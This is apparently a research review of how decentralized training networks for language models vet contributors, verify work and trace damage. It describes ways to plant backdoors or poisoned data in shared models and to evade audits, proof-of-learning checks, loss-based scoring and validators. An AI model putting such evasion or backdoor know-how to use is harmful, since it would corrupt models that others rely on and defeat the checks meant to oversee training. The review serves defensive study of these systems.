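| Proof of personhood, such as an iris scan | One person registering many times | People who can't or won't use the scheme | Can pay other people to register for him |

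Whitelists offer the strongest protection against fake identities, but only if the organisers know whom they are approving. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a network that admitted only institutions with a valid digital credential, and the network rejected all 15,785 attempts by fakes to take part in training. According to the paper, a careless or corrupt issuer could still let fakes in by giving credentials to institutions that don't exist.

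Proof of personhood fits training networks poorly. It can ensure that each person has one vote, but a training node is a machine, and one honest company may want to run several. It also does not verify that a node does its work properly.

Deposits and computing requirements protect large networks better than small ones. With 1,000 honest nodes of eight GPUs each, an attacker would need 8,000 GPUs to match them, compared with 160 in the 20-node example. Today's open runs combine only about 20 updates per round, so these costs alone give them little protection. Deposits also deter only attacks the network can detect, since an attacker who plants a backdoor without failing a check gets the deposit back.

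## Can a node prove that it did the work it was assigned?

Bans and lost deposits deter an attacker only if the network can tell that an update is false. Comparing updates with each other gives only weak evidence, because an honest update can look unusual and a hostile one can look normal. A stricter check tests whether the update matches what training on the assigned text would have produced. If the organisers fix the starting model, the text, the settings and the random choices, only one update is correct, apart from rounding differences, and a node cannot add a backdoor without failing the check.

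### Repeating the work

The simplest check is to have other machines do the same work and compare the results. Volunteer computing projects have done this for more than two decades. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley launched in 1999, used home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The project ranked volunteers by how much work they had done, and some tried to climb the rankings by sending back results they had never computed. Others altered the software to run faster, which risked wrong results. The organisers therefore sent each piece of the recordings to several volunteers and compared their answers.

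BOINC, the general platform that grew out of SETI@home, made duplicating work a standard feature. A project can duplicate less of the work it gives to computers with a long record of correct results, as long as it still checks those computers at random. It can also send the duplicates only to computers of a similar type, because different processors may round numbers differently.

A false result in SETI@home spoiled the analysis of one piece of a recording, and the organisers could send that piece out again. In training, every round starts from the result of the previous one, so the network must either wait for each check or continue and be prepared to undo later rounds if the check fails. Computing every update twice also takes twice the hardware for the same amount of training.

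Duplication also fails if both copies of a job go to colluding nodes, which can submit the same false update. If seven of 16 nodes are colluding and the organisers pick two at random, the chance of picking two colluding nodes is 7/16 × 6/15, or 17.5%.

### What random audits catch

Repeating only a random sample of the work takes much less compute. With about 17 updates per round, as in Covenant-72B, auditing 5% of them would occupy roughly one extra machine. Each node must publish a hash of its results before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, a dishonest node could do its assigned work only in the rounds that the auditor will check.

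Suppose a node takes part in T rounds and cheats in a share c of them, and the auditor repeats each round with probability a. One bad round escapes with probability 1 − a. There are c × T bad rounds, so the chance of catching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − a)^(c × T)

In a run of 5,500 rounds, about as long as Covenant-72B's, a node that cheats in 1% of rounds cheats 55 times. If the auditor repeats 5% of the rounds, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁵, or about 94%. A node that cheats only once has a 95% chance of escaping.

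Shorter jobs give the auditor fewer opportunities to catch a cheat. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider a 200-step fine-tuning job in which the auditor checks ten steps. The chance of catching a cheat is 5% if one step is bad, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are.

Free riders are easier to catch than saboteurs, because they have to skip a lot of work to save much money. Audits work better against backdoors that take more rounds to plant. In Zhang and colleagues' word predictor, which limited the size of updates, a standard backdoor needed 40 attacking rounds to become fully reliable. A 5% audit would have an 87% chance of catching at least one of those rounds. Without a size limit, one round was enough in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

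A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but only against attackers who care about money. If P is the chance of being caught, G the gain from cheating and S the deposit at stake, cheating doesn't pay as long as

P × S > (1 − P) × G

If P is 5%, the deposit has to be more than 19 times the gain. Gorbunov and colleagues combine audits with bans and don't require a deposit, but a ban does little to deter an attacker who only needs to corrupt one round.

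If a node alters its parameters once and then trains correctly from the altered values, an auditor who repeats a later step will find nothing wrong. To repeat a step, the auditor needs the parameters and the training software's running averages of past gradients, random-number state and position in the data. In Covenant-72B, the auditor also needs the parts of earlier updates that compression left out, which each node keeps. The hashed record has to include all of this, and the auditor has to check how the node arrived at it.

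Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of detection by auditing unusual steps more often. Their system ranks steps by the reported change in loss and the size of the update, then concentrates checks on the top 15%. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, this group included nine of the 15 steps in which the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate, but only one of the 15 in which it had skipped the update.

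The ranking cut the time needed to audit a smaller model by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer altered the learning rate. When the trainer skipped updates instead, the ranking made the audit take 38% longer, because the auditor spent most checks on the wrong steps. The researchers also set the number of checks using knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An attacker who knows the ranking rule can try to make a harmful step look ordinary, so purely random checks are probably safer against sabotage.

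### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a record of the journey as well as the finished model. They had two uses in mind. An owner could prove that a stolen model was theirs, and the organiser of a distributed run could check the work of untrusted machines. The method works as follows:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples each step used, along with the settings and hashes of the data.
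2. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps.
4. The verifier accepts the record if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

The last step has to allow for small differences because repeating the same training doesn't give exactly the same numbers. These differences are negligible over a short stretch of training but grow over a full run. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps of training a small image classifier, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the entire run from the same starting point and with the same data order, the error was 96% of that distance. A verifier therefore can't check the work by retraining the model and comparing the end results.

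To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training changes a model in small steps, so a false record pieced together by a forger would contain conspicuously large changes. They also argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible starting point takes at least as much computing as training it.

A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers showed that forgers don't have to work backwards. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, forged records that passed the verifier's checks at a small fraction of the cost of training. They exploited two weaknesses:

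- The verifier's tolerance is fixed. A forger can invent a record in which every change is smaller than the tolerance, so any stretch that the verifier repeats ends up close enough. This worked even when the verifier checked every stretch.
- The verifier's choice is predictable. A forger can do honest work in the places that the verifier will look at and invent the rest.

The tolerance also causes trouble because the verifier reduces the differences between millions of parameters to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can therefore pass the same test.

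Random selection solves the problem of the predictable choice. The organisers of a training network can also prescribe the data and settings, unlike the courts or companies that might have to settle who owns a model. The forged records relied on settings that no organiser would have assigned, so prescribing the settings rules out these forgeries, but not every possible one. Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

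Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, kept the tolerance but measured it more carefully, by running honest training on ten kinds of GPU and recording how much the gradients differed. A committee then repeats random stretches of a trainer's work and rejects any whose gradients differ from the committee's by more than the honest runs differed from each other. It checks the whole spread of differences, so averaging can't hide a large change to a few parameters.

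In the tests, the check caught dropped batches, outdated gradients, low-precision arithmetic and tampered data every time. An attacker who knew the limits and stayed inside them failed to change the model's answers as intended, though the same kind of attacker beat proof-of-learning. Under fixed settings, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches, and the whole system added 14.3% to the computation. The results are encouraging, but they depend on an honest majority in the committee and cover only deviations that show up in the gradients. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored averages.

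### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If two nodes do the same work and disagree, a referee has to find out which of them is wrong. Refereed delegation, an older idea from cryptography, lets a referee do this without enough computing power to have done the whole job itself. The two nodes narrow their disagreement to a tiny piece of work, and the referee checks only that piece. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to the training of neural networks.

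Suppose two nodes have each run the same 8,000 training steps and report different results. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps.

1. Both nodes send the referee a hash of each checkpoint. The hashes agree up to, say, the seventh and differ at the eighth, so the dispute lies in the 400 steps between them.
2. Both nodes repeat those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ.
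3. Both nodes repeat those 20 steps and save a checkpoint after each one. This identifies a single disputed step.
4. Both nodes send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where they disagree, which may be one multiplication of two tables of numbers.
5. The referee checks that operation, repeating it if necessary, and rejects the result of the node that got it wrong.

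Each node has to repeat about 5% of the training (420 of 8,000 steps), and only when there is a dispute. According to Arun and colleagues, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Storage is a bigger burden, since twenty checkpoints of a model with eight billion parameters take up a few hundred gigabytes.

This method works if even one of the nodes assigned to a job is honest, because that node wins every dispute. A majority vote among five nodes, by contrast, fails if three of them collude. But if all the nodes assigned to a job collude, they report the same false result and no dispute arises. An attacker with many Sybil identities therefore has a good chance of defeating the method when only two nodes share each job. The method also at least doubles the computation needed for training, because every job runs at least twice even if all the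 nodes are honest.

### Why honest GPUs disagree

Refereed delegation compares hashes, and a hash changes completely if a single digit of the hashed data changes. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can differ between GPUs. Two honest nodes with different GPUs would therefore constantly report each other's results as wrong.

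Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different models split them differently, so two models can get different results for the same sum.

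*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Chips from different makers also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

Gensyn, where Arun and colleagues work, built a software library called RepOps to remove these differences. RepOps performs the additions inside each operation in the same order on every GPU, which leaves some of each GPU's processors idle. The table shows how much longer training took with RepOps than with standard software.

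| Model | GPU | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Nvidia T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Nvidia A100 | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Nvidia T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Nvidia A100 | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion (adapter only) | Nvidia A100 | 126% |

Even in the best case, running each job twice with RepOps takes about 3.3 times as much computing time as running it once with standard software. The ratio may be higher for a large language model, because these tests used 32-bit numbers throughout. Developers normally do most of the training with shorter numbers, which modern GPUs process much faster.

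The 2025 version of RepOps also worked only on single GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since removed that restriction. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on a cluster of machines in a way that lets anyone repeat any step exactly on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. To do this, they fixed the order of the training text and the order in which numbers are added, both within each chip and between machines. Because no volunteer could repeat the whole run, they want many people to check a few steps each. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, which volunteers may miss if they have not yet checked every step.

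An option with less overhead is to require the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the node. Xia and colleagues did this and exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The required settings and records lengthened the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text sequences. An open network would need a matching auditor for every kind of machine that volunteers bring.

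Exact checks also reject harmless or even useful departures from the instructions, such as training on more text than assigned. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) therefore score updates by their usefulness instead.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, which is called attestation. Organisers could accept only updates with a signed statement that they came from the official training software, so nobody would have to repeat the work to check it.

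Hardware attestation is far faster than a cryptographic proof, but participants have to trust the chip's maker and the design of its sealed area. Su and colleagues call attestation an incomplete safeguard because AI programs running in secure hardware may still be open to attacks through the chip's internal workings or the computer around it. Training networks are particularly hard to protect because the attacker may own the machine and can work on it undisturbed for months. Many consumer GPUs also don't support attestation, so requiring it would exclude some of the volunteers that decentralized training is meant to attract.

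### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a node show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the parameters. The node translates the computation into a very large set of equations, then produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, without secure hardware and without repeating the work.

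Producing the proof is slow and takes a lot of memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also reports that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU for models with three to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the proof of one step uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software works through the layers one at a time.

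| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | One full training step | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models, 3–13 billion | One step of adapter training | 2–4 minutes |
| VFT (2025) | Language model, size not reported | One step of adapter training | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language model, 13 billion | The finished model's score on a short text | about 2 minutes |

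The figures for VFT come from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Such figures are hard to compare, and those reported for the same system can differ widely. For zkDL, another system tested on a network with ten million parameters, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports less than a second per update, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds.

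Adapter training is easier to prove than full training because most of the model stays fixed. If full training also took 1,000 times as long to prove, a node in a run like Covenant-72B would need two weeks to prove 20 minutes of work. Proofs of full training are therefore impractical for large decentralized runs unless proving becomes at least several hundred times faster.

The last system in the table, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), avoids this overhead by proving how well the finished model scores on a test rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor picks the test text, then proves the model's score on that text. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, although the reported two minutes is a sum of separately measured operations, not the time for one complete proof. This could show that a hidden model is as good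 as its owner claims. It would be little help against a backdoor, because a backdoored model gets a normal score unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the test text.

### Correct training on poisoned data

All these methods check the calculation but not whether the data is poisoned. Xia and colleagues explicitly say that their audits cannot catch poisoned data if the trainer recorded it truthfully. An auditor who repeats a step with the same poisoned examples gets the same poisoned update, and so does an honest partner in refereed delegation. Secure hardware will correctly run the official software on any text its owner supplies, including poisoned text.

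When the organisers assign the text, a node still has little freedom to alter it. The auditor can compare the text's hash with the published one, so a node that added its own poisoned examples would fail the check. The remaining danger is poisoned text that was already in the organisers' collection.

Private data cannot be compared with a published text. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a hospital or company trained correctly on its records without revealing them, but it would not show who wrote those records or why. An attacker who picks his own data can therefore harm the model and still present a valid proof that he did the work.

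## How do open training networks vet their contributors in practice?

Covenant-72B's organisers judged updates by how much they improved the model, rather than checking that nodes had followed instructions exactly. Lidin and colleagues presented their scoring system, Gauntlet, in May 2025 after a first live test in which anyone could help train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network of "subnets" that each pay participants in tokens for one kind of work.

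### How Gauntlet scores an update

The validator measures the shared model's loss on a small random batch of text, D. It then applies one node's update, Δ, and measures the loss again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)

Here θ is the current parameters and L is the loss, so a positive score means the update helped. The step size β is smaller than the one used for training because a single node's update is noisier than an average of many. With larger steps, the researchers got more negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

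All updates are public, so a node could get a good score by copying someone else's update before the round closes. An owner could also submit one update under several identities. To catch both tricks, the network assigns each node its own text in every round. The validator works out the LossScore once on the assigned text and once on random other text, then keeps a running average of which one is higher:

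new μ = γ × μ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and γ determines how slowly the average changes. If an honest node's update helps more on its assigned text in 80% of tests, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update has no connection to the copier's assigned text, so it helps more on that text in only about half the tests, and μ settles around 0.

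The validator also runs cheaper checks on a larger number of nodes. It penalises nodes that miss the short upload window, send nothing or use the wrong format. To check that a node is working from the current model, it asks for a few of the node's parameters, N in total, and compares them with its own:

SyncScore = (1 / (α × N)) × Σ |validator's value − node's value|

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each round moved every parameter up or down by the same amount, α, so the score is roughly the number of rounds by which the node's copy is out of sync. A score above 3 counts as a failure. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, and five in a row reduce it to about 24% of its earlier value. But the node reports these parameters itself, so a hostile owner could keep a correct copy of the model for this check and train a different one.

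### From scores to places and payment

LossScores varied a lot from round to round, and the validators could test only five nodes per round. They therefore treated each test as a match, ranking the five nodes by LossScore and updating their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A node's overall score was its rating multiplied by μ. The network averaged the updates of the 15 nodes with the highest overall scores, weighting them equally, and ignored the rest.

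In simulations, a node that trained on twice the usual amount of text earned a higher rating, and a node that fell three rounds behind earned a lower one. The researchers did not report simulating a deliberate attacker. The live run lasted 20,000 rounds, and the model scored within half a percentage point of a similar centrally trained model on three benchmarks.

Gauntlet also uses the overall scores to divide up the payments. If S is a node's overall score, its share is

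(S − lowest score)² / (sum of the same quantity for all nodes)

The researchers square the scores to discourage owners from splitting their hardware among many weak nodes. For example, if the lowest score is zero and scores are proportional to computing power, an owner who runs ten GPUs as one node might score 10 and have a weight of 10² = 100. Ten nodes with one GPU each would then score 1 each and have a combined weight of 10 × 1² = 10, so the owner would lose 90% of the weight by splitting.

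Neither assumption is safe. Ratings depend on who beats whom, so ten times the computing power may not bring ten times the score. If the score grows only with the square root of computing power, the large node scores √10 and has a weight of 10, the same as the ten small nodes combined. If the score grows more slowly, splitting the large node into small ones increases the total weight.

The lowest score can also fall below zero, because μ can be negative. If the worst node in the network scores −10, the large node has a weight of 20² = 400, while the ten small nodes together have 10 × 11² = 1,210. In this example, splitting increases the owner's total weight whenever the lowest score is below about −3.2. An owner could lower that score by registering one deliberately bad node.

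The squaring affects only payment. Each of the top 15 nodes has the same influence on the model, so an attacker who doesn't care about money gains influence by splitting one node into several smaller ones, as long as they still rank in the top 15. Ten of them would supply two-thirds of the average.

### What can get past the scores?

Lidin and colleagues admit that a node may be malicious in ways the scores don't detect, and that a single bad update can do damage before the node loses its place, for example by being so large that it disrupts training. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, they therefore scaled all updates to the same length before averaging. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of hostile and faulty nodes and did not slow training in a simulation where every node cooperated.

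A hostile node might get more than one chance to submit a harmful update between loss tests. The validators tested five nodes per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in each average had no loss test in that round. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet, reports that about 200 GPUs took part and that a round lasts 84 seconds. If each GPU was a separate node, a node faced a loss test about once every 40 rounds, or roughly every 56 minutes. Between tests, a highly rated node only had to pass the checks that need little compute.

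A backdoor could probably pass the loss test too, though this is an inference from how the score works, and no published experiment appears to have tried it. The score measures loss on ordinary text, which the backdoors planted by Biswas and colleagues and by Ersoy and colleagues barely changed. An attacker could train properly on the assigned text, add a small change that plants the backdoor, and still earn a good rating and payment from the network. The attack would be expensive because the attacker would need enough hardware to compete with the best honest nodes.

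*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training data that improved a model's results on a published benchmark and also planted a backdoor. Benchmark results improved in all 30 combinations of task, model family and attack scenario, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%. Poisoned examples made up 2% to 10% of the data for each task. The victim trained on the data directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive averaging.

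### What changed for Covenant-72B

For the much larger run that ended in March 2026, Lidin and colleagues raised the maximum number of updates per round from 15 to 20 and scaled updates relative to the median length. If 16 updates have a length of about 1 and another has a length of 100, the median is still about 1, so the huge update can't dominate the average. This would fail if more than half of the updates were inflated. Like any size limit, it also lets an attacker shift the model gradually with updates of normal size.

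On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and the network used 16.9 of them, leaving out about 31%. Some of those left out failed the checks, were of low quality or looked like copies. Others may have been surplus, because the organisers kept slightly more nodes active than they needed so that they could quickly replace any that dropped out. But the average number used was well below the limit of 20, so lack of room probably doesn't explain most of the rejections. The researchers give no breakdown by reason, so the number of hostile nodes is unknown.

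The number of independent participants is also uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity on Bittensor can change hands. However, one owner can hold several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 separate owners.

The organisers also did not know exactly how much text each node had processed. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, explains that nodes sent only their updates and could speed up their own software. When the team noticed that nodes had become faster, it shortened the time allowed for each round.

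### Duels between whole models

After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves replaced the training system on Covenant's former subnet with a contest called Teutonic. Participants no longer contribute to a shared average. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, each challenger submits a complete model, and validators compare its loss with that of the reigning "king" on 10,000 samples of text. The winner receives all the subnet's rewards until another model beats it.

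The contest produced a ten-billion-parameter model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels between 2 June and 10 August 2026. Each challenger had started from the best model at the time.

This design is probably easier to backdoor than Gauntlet. A winning model completely replaces the old one, so no honest updates dilute a backdoor hidden in it. The backdoor would still have to survive later challengers' training, unless the attacker won near the end of the contest.

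### Secret checks and approved lists

IOTA, a pipeline network built by the company Macrocosmos, checks whether nodes have followed instructions. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes the design for its launch in June 2025. A central server called the orchestrator gives each node some of the model's layers and records the data that passes between nodes. Validators secretly pick a node at random, repeat part of its training and compare the activations. A node that passes receives a fixed payment for each batch it processed, so it has no reason to experiment with better methods.

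A second check covers the averaging of parameters between nodes that hold the same layers. The software divides the parameters into one part for each pair of nodes, and both nodes in a pair separately calculate the average for their part. With 50 nodes there are 1,225 pairs, and each node shares one part with each of the other 49. If a node falsifies its results, they therefore conflict with those of almost every other node. In the researchers' illustration, ten nodes that falsify results stand out clearly among 50.

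Quinque and colleagues argue that cheating nodes can't coordinate because each node knows only its own assignments. If ten cheats did find one another, they would form 45 of the 1,225 pairs and could falsify 3.7% of the parameters without any disagreement. The check also has a more basic limitation, because it covers only the averaging. If a node uploads poisoned parameters, honest pairs will average them correctly and get matching results.

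The researchers also proposed tracing bad activations by sending text through the network along random routes and recording the loss at the end. Nodes that often appear on high-loss routes become suspects. They tested this only in a toy simulation with five layers of five nodes, where a bad node raised the loss by 10%. They left the method out of the first release. It assumes that nodes in different layers don't collude, and it would miss a backdoor that left the loss unchanged.

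INTELLECT-1 and Psyche, the Nous Research network that trained Consilience, relied on whitelists. Approval was especially important for INTELLECT-1, because nobody in its ring could score every node's update separately. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche's whitelist as temporary. The plan is to begin with a permissioned test network and move towards full decentralization, at which point Psyche would need other safeguards.

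| System | What a contribution has to pass | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelists (INTELLECT-1, Psyche) | The organisers' approval of the contributor | An intruder on an approved machine |
| Gauntlet (Covenant-72B) | Scores for lowering the loss on assigned and random text | A backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged |
| IOTA | A secret repeat of some of the node's work | Cheating while no validator is checking that node |
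| Teutonic | A lower loss than the current best model | A backdoor in a winning model |

### Who checks the validator?

These scoring systems work only if the validators are honest. Bittensor allows several validators to score the same nodes and combines their scores. Each validator must stake tokens, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty behaviour. In Gauntlet's first version, however, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of the top 15 nodes and the saved copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that later versions could remove.

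Covenant-72B also depended on one validator, either the one with the largest stake or the most trustworthy one, to maintain the checkpoints. Covenant AI reports that this validator sometimes became unstable, for example by running out of memory, which could cause nodes to fall out of sync.

An attacker who took over that validator could do far more damage than one who controlled a node. The attacker could select only their own updates or publish an altered checkpoint for newcomers to load. The SyncScore might help the attack, because it compares nodes against the validator's copy of the model. Honest nodes that kept the unaltered version could fail the check and lose their places.

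Adding validators helps only if they do their own tests. Bittensor pays validators according to how close their scores are to the average. Mentat Minds' *Weight Copying in Bittensor* explains that a dishonest validator can wait for the others to publish their scores, then submit the average as its own and be paid in full without testing anything. Matching scores from several validators may therefore come from only one validator's tests.

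Covenant-72B also depended on a single cloud company, Cloudflare. Nodes exchanged all their updates through its storage, which gave the organisers reliable timestamps and meant participants didn't have to connect directly to one another. Lidin and colleagues concede in the earlier Gauntlet paper that this makes the system only as reliable as the cloud provider.

Whoever controls the blockchain's software can change the rules for everyone, and control of that software was central to Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Steeves of effectively controlling the three-person group in charge of network upgrades. Dare also accused him of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves replied that he has no power to do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder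 denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). These are claims by opposing sides in a business dispute, and Dare did not accuse Steeves of tampering with a model.

Central control can also be useful in an emergency. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that Bittensor's core developers halted the blockchain when thieves stole about $8 million in tokens. Nothing suggests that the theft affected any training, but the losses would have been harder to limit if nobody could stop the network.

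### What has happened in live networks

At least one attacker has sabotaged a live training network with bad updates. According to the guide Learn Bittensor, someone discovered on a Christmas Day that updates containing very large numbers could disrupt the whole Templar subnet, where Covenant-72B later trained. The developers worked for 48 hours to fix the problem and then strengthened the defences. The guide doesn't give the year, but it was probably 2024, because training a 70-billion-parameter model is described as a future plan. Scaling updates to a common length should prevent this kind of attack.

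Most of the other known cases involve free riding. Learn Bittensor describes participants who copied updates from other nodes' storage, and others who earned a high score, then switched off their machines and kept receiving rewards. A saboteur could also exploit a score that falls slowly. The nodes in Templar Research's network that obtained valid fingerprints for a cheaper model's answers were also free riding.

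The same thing happens on subnets that don't train a shared model. Participants in a contest to build shopping agents scored above 90% by submitting programs with the answers already written into them. Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that some participants disguised the answers with a simple cipher when the organisers began looking for them.

TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF* quotes Dare's lesson from Templar's early days as "Don't fight your miners" ("miners" is Bittensor's word for nodes). He meant that organisers should design rewards so that useful work is also the most profitable. This is sensible advice for dealing with free riders, but it won't stop an attacker who is willing to lose money.

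When the reward system fails, people have to intervene. Crucible Labs, which runs a validator on Bittensor, expects the owner of a subnet with a known exploit to pause registration, which stops payments to everyone on that subnet. If the owner refuses, Crucible Labs will probably withdraw its support. It also asks for a written explanation of the exploit and the fix. These measures can cut off an attacker's income, but they don't repair a model the attacker has already changed.

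As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone planting a backdoor or poisoning the training data in a live decentralized run. This is fairly good evidence that no one has severely sabotaged a run, because a ruined model would have a high loss and poor benchmark results. Covenant-72B's results make it unlikely that anyone seriously damaged its general abilities.

The same record provides much less evidence about backdoors, because the usual tests would miss them. Attackers have also had few targets. When Blagoev and colleagues published their attacks on shared reinforcement learning in November 2025, they knew of no active network of that kind that paid its participants. The finished models have mostly been well behind the best available ones, so attackers have little reason to spend money corrupting them.

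Even a thorough search of the existing models would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 45% of all such training runs contained a backdoor, investigators who examined five finished runs with a perfect detector would still have a 5% chance of finding no backdoors, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

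## Why is it hard to trace damage back to its source?

If investigators find a backdoor in a finished model, they must still find the updates that planted it and then identify the party behind those updates. Each of these three tasks can fail on its own. A model may be visibly damaged even though no single update looks responsible, and an obviously bad update may lead only to an account that its owner abandoned months ago.

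### From a bad answer to a name

Backdoors are hard to notice, and testers can't try every possible trigger. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, which allows almost 69 billion two-token triggers. Testers would also have to recognise that the model's answer was wrong.

It is hard to find the update that caused the damage because averaging combines the updates from all the nodes. Once the nodes have deleted the individual updates, nobody can tell from the model which one changed a parameter. If an attacker changes the model gradually, no single update is responsible. Later training also makes the damage harder to trace because it changes the same parameters again.

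Compression also makes damage harder to trace. In Covenant-72B, each node kept the changes it hadn't sent yet and shrank them by 5% per round, so about half of an unsent change remained after 14 rounds. An update could therefore partly reflect text the node had processed hours earlier.

The last task is to connect the update to a person or organisation. The node may have left the run long ago. New identities are easy to obtain, and an identity on Bittensor can change hands, so its current owner may not have been involved in the attack. The owner at the time may also have been a victim of an intruder or of poisoned data. In pipeline parallelism, the evidence can even point to the wrong machine, because errors can grow as they pass through honest nodes, as Dolatabadi and colleagues warn.

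### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

Some networks hide individual updates because an update can reveal the private data used to compute it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites research that reconstructed training data from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

In a common design, every two nodes agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three nodes want to add up their values for one parameter. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11:

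| Node | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 + 7 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20 + 11 | −6 |
| C | 4 | −7 − 11 | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 12 without learning any node's true value. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, which makes each message look random. They also need a way to remove the masks of nodes that disconnect.

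Suppose C is hostile and uses −100 instead of 4. It sends −118, and the total becomes −92. The server can detect that something is wrong, but not which node caused it.

The server could repeat the round without C, compare the new total of 8 with the original total, and work out that C contributed −100. But the same comparison would reveal an honest node's private update, so a secure system has to prevent it, even when it would expose an attacker.

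Covenant-72B avoided this conflict because its training text wasn't private and all nodes could read the updates. Hospitals and banks can't avoid it so easily. Robust aggregation would help them, but it has to compare updates, and most secure aggregation systems can only add them together. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls the compatibility of the two methods unclear. *Encryptability As a Coordinate Choice* (2026), a paper on quantum neural networks, recommends its own encrypted system only for groups that have verified their members' identities, because the server can't inspect updates.

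### Checking an update without seeing it

A node can still prove some facts about a hidden update. In RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, each node commits to its masked numbers so it can't change them later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the update stays within a size limit. If the proof fails, the server knows which node sent it.

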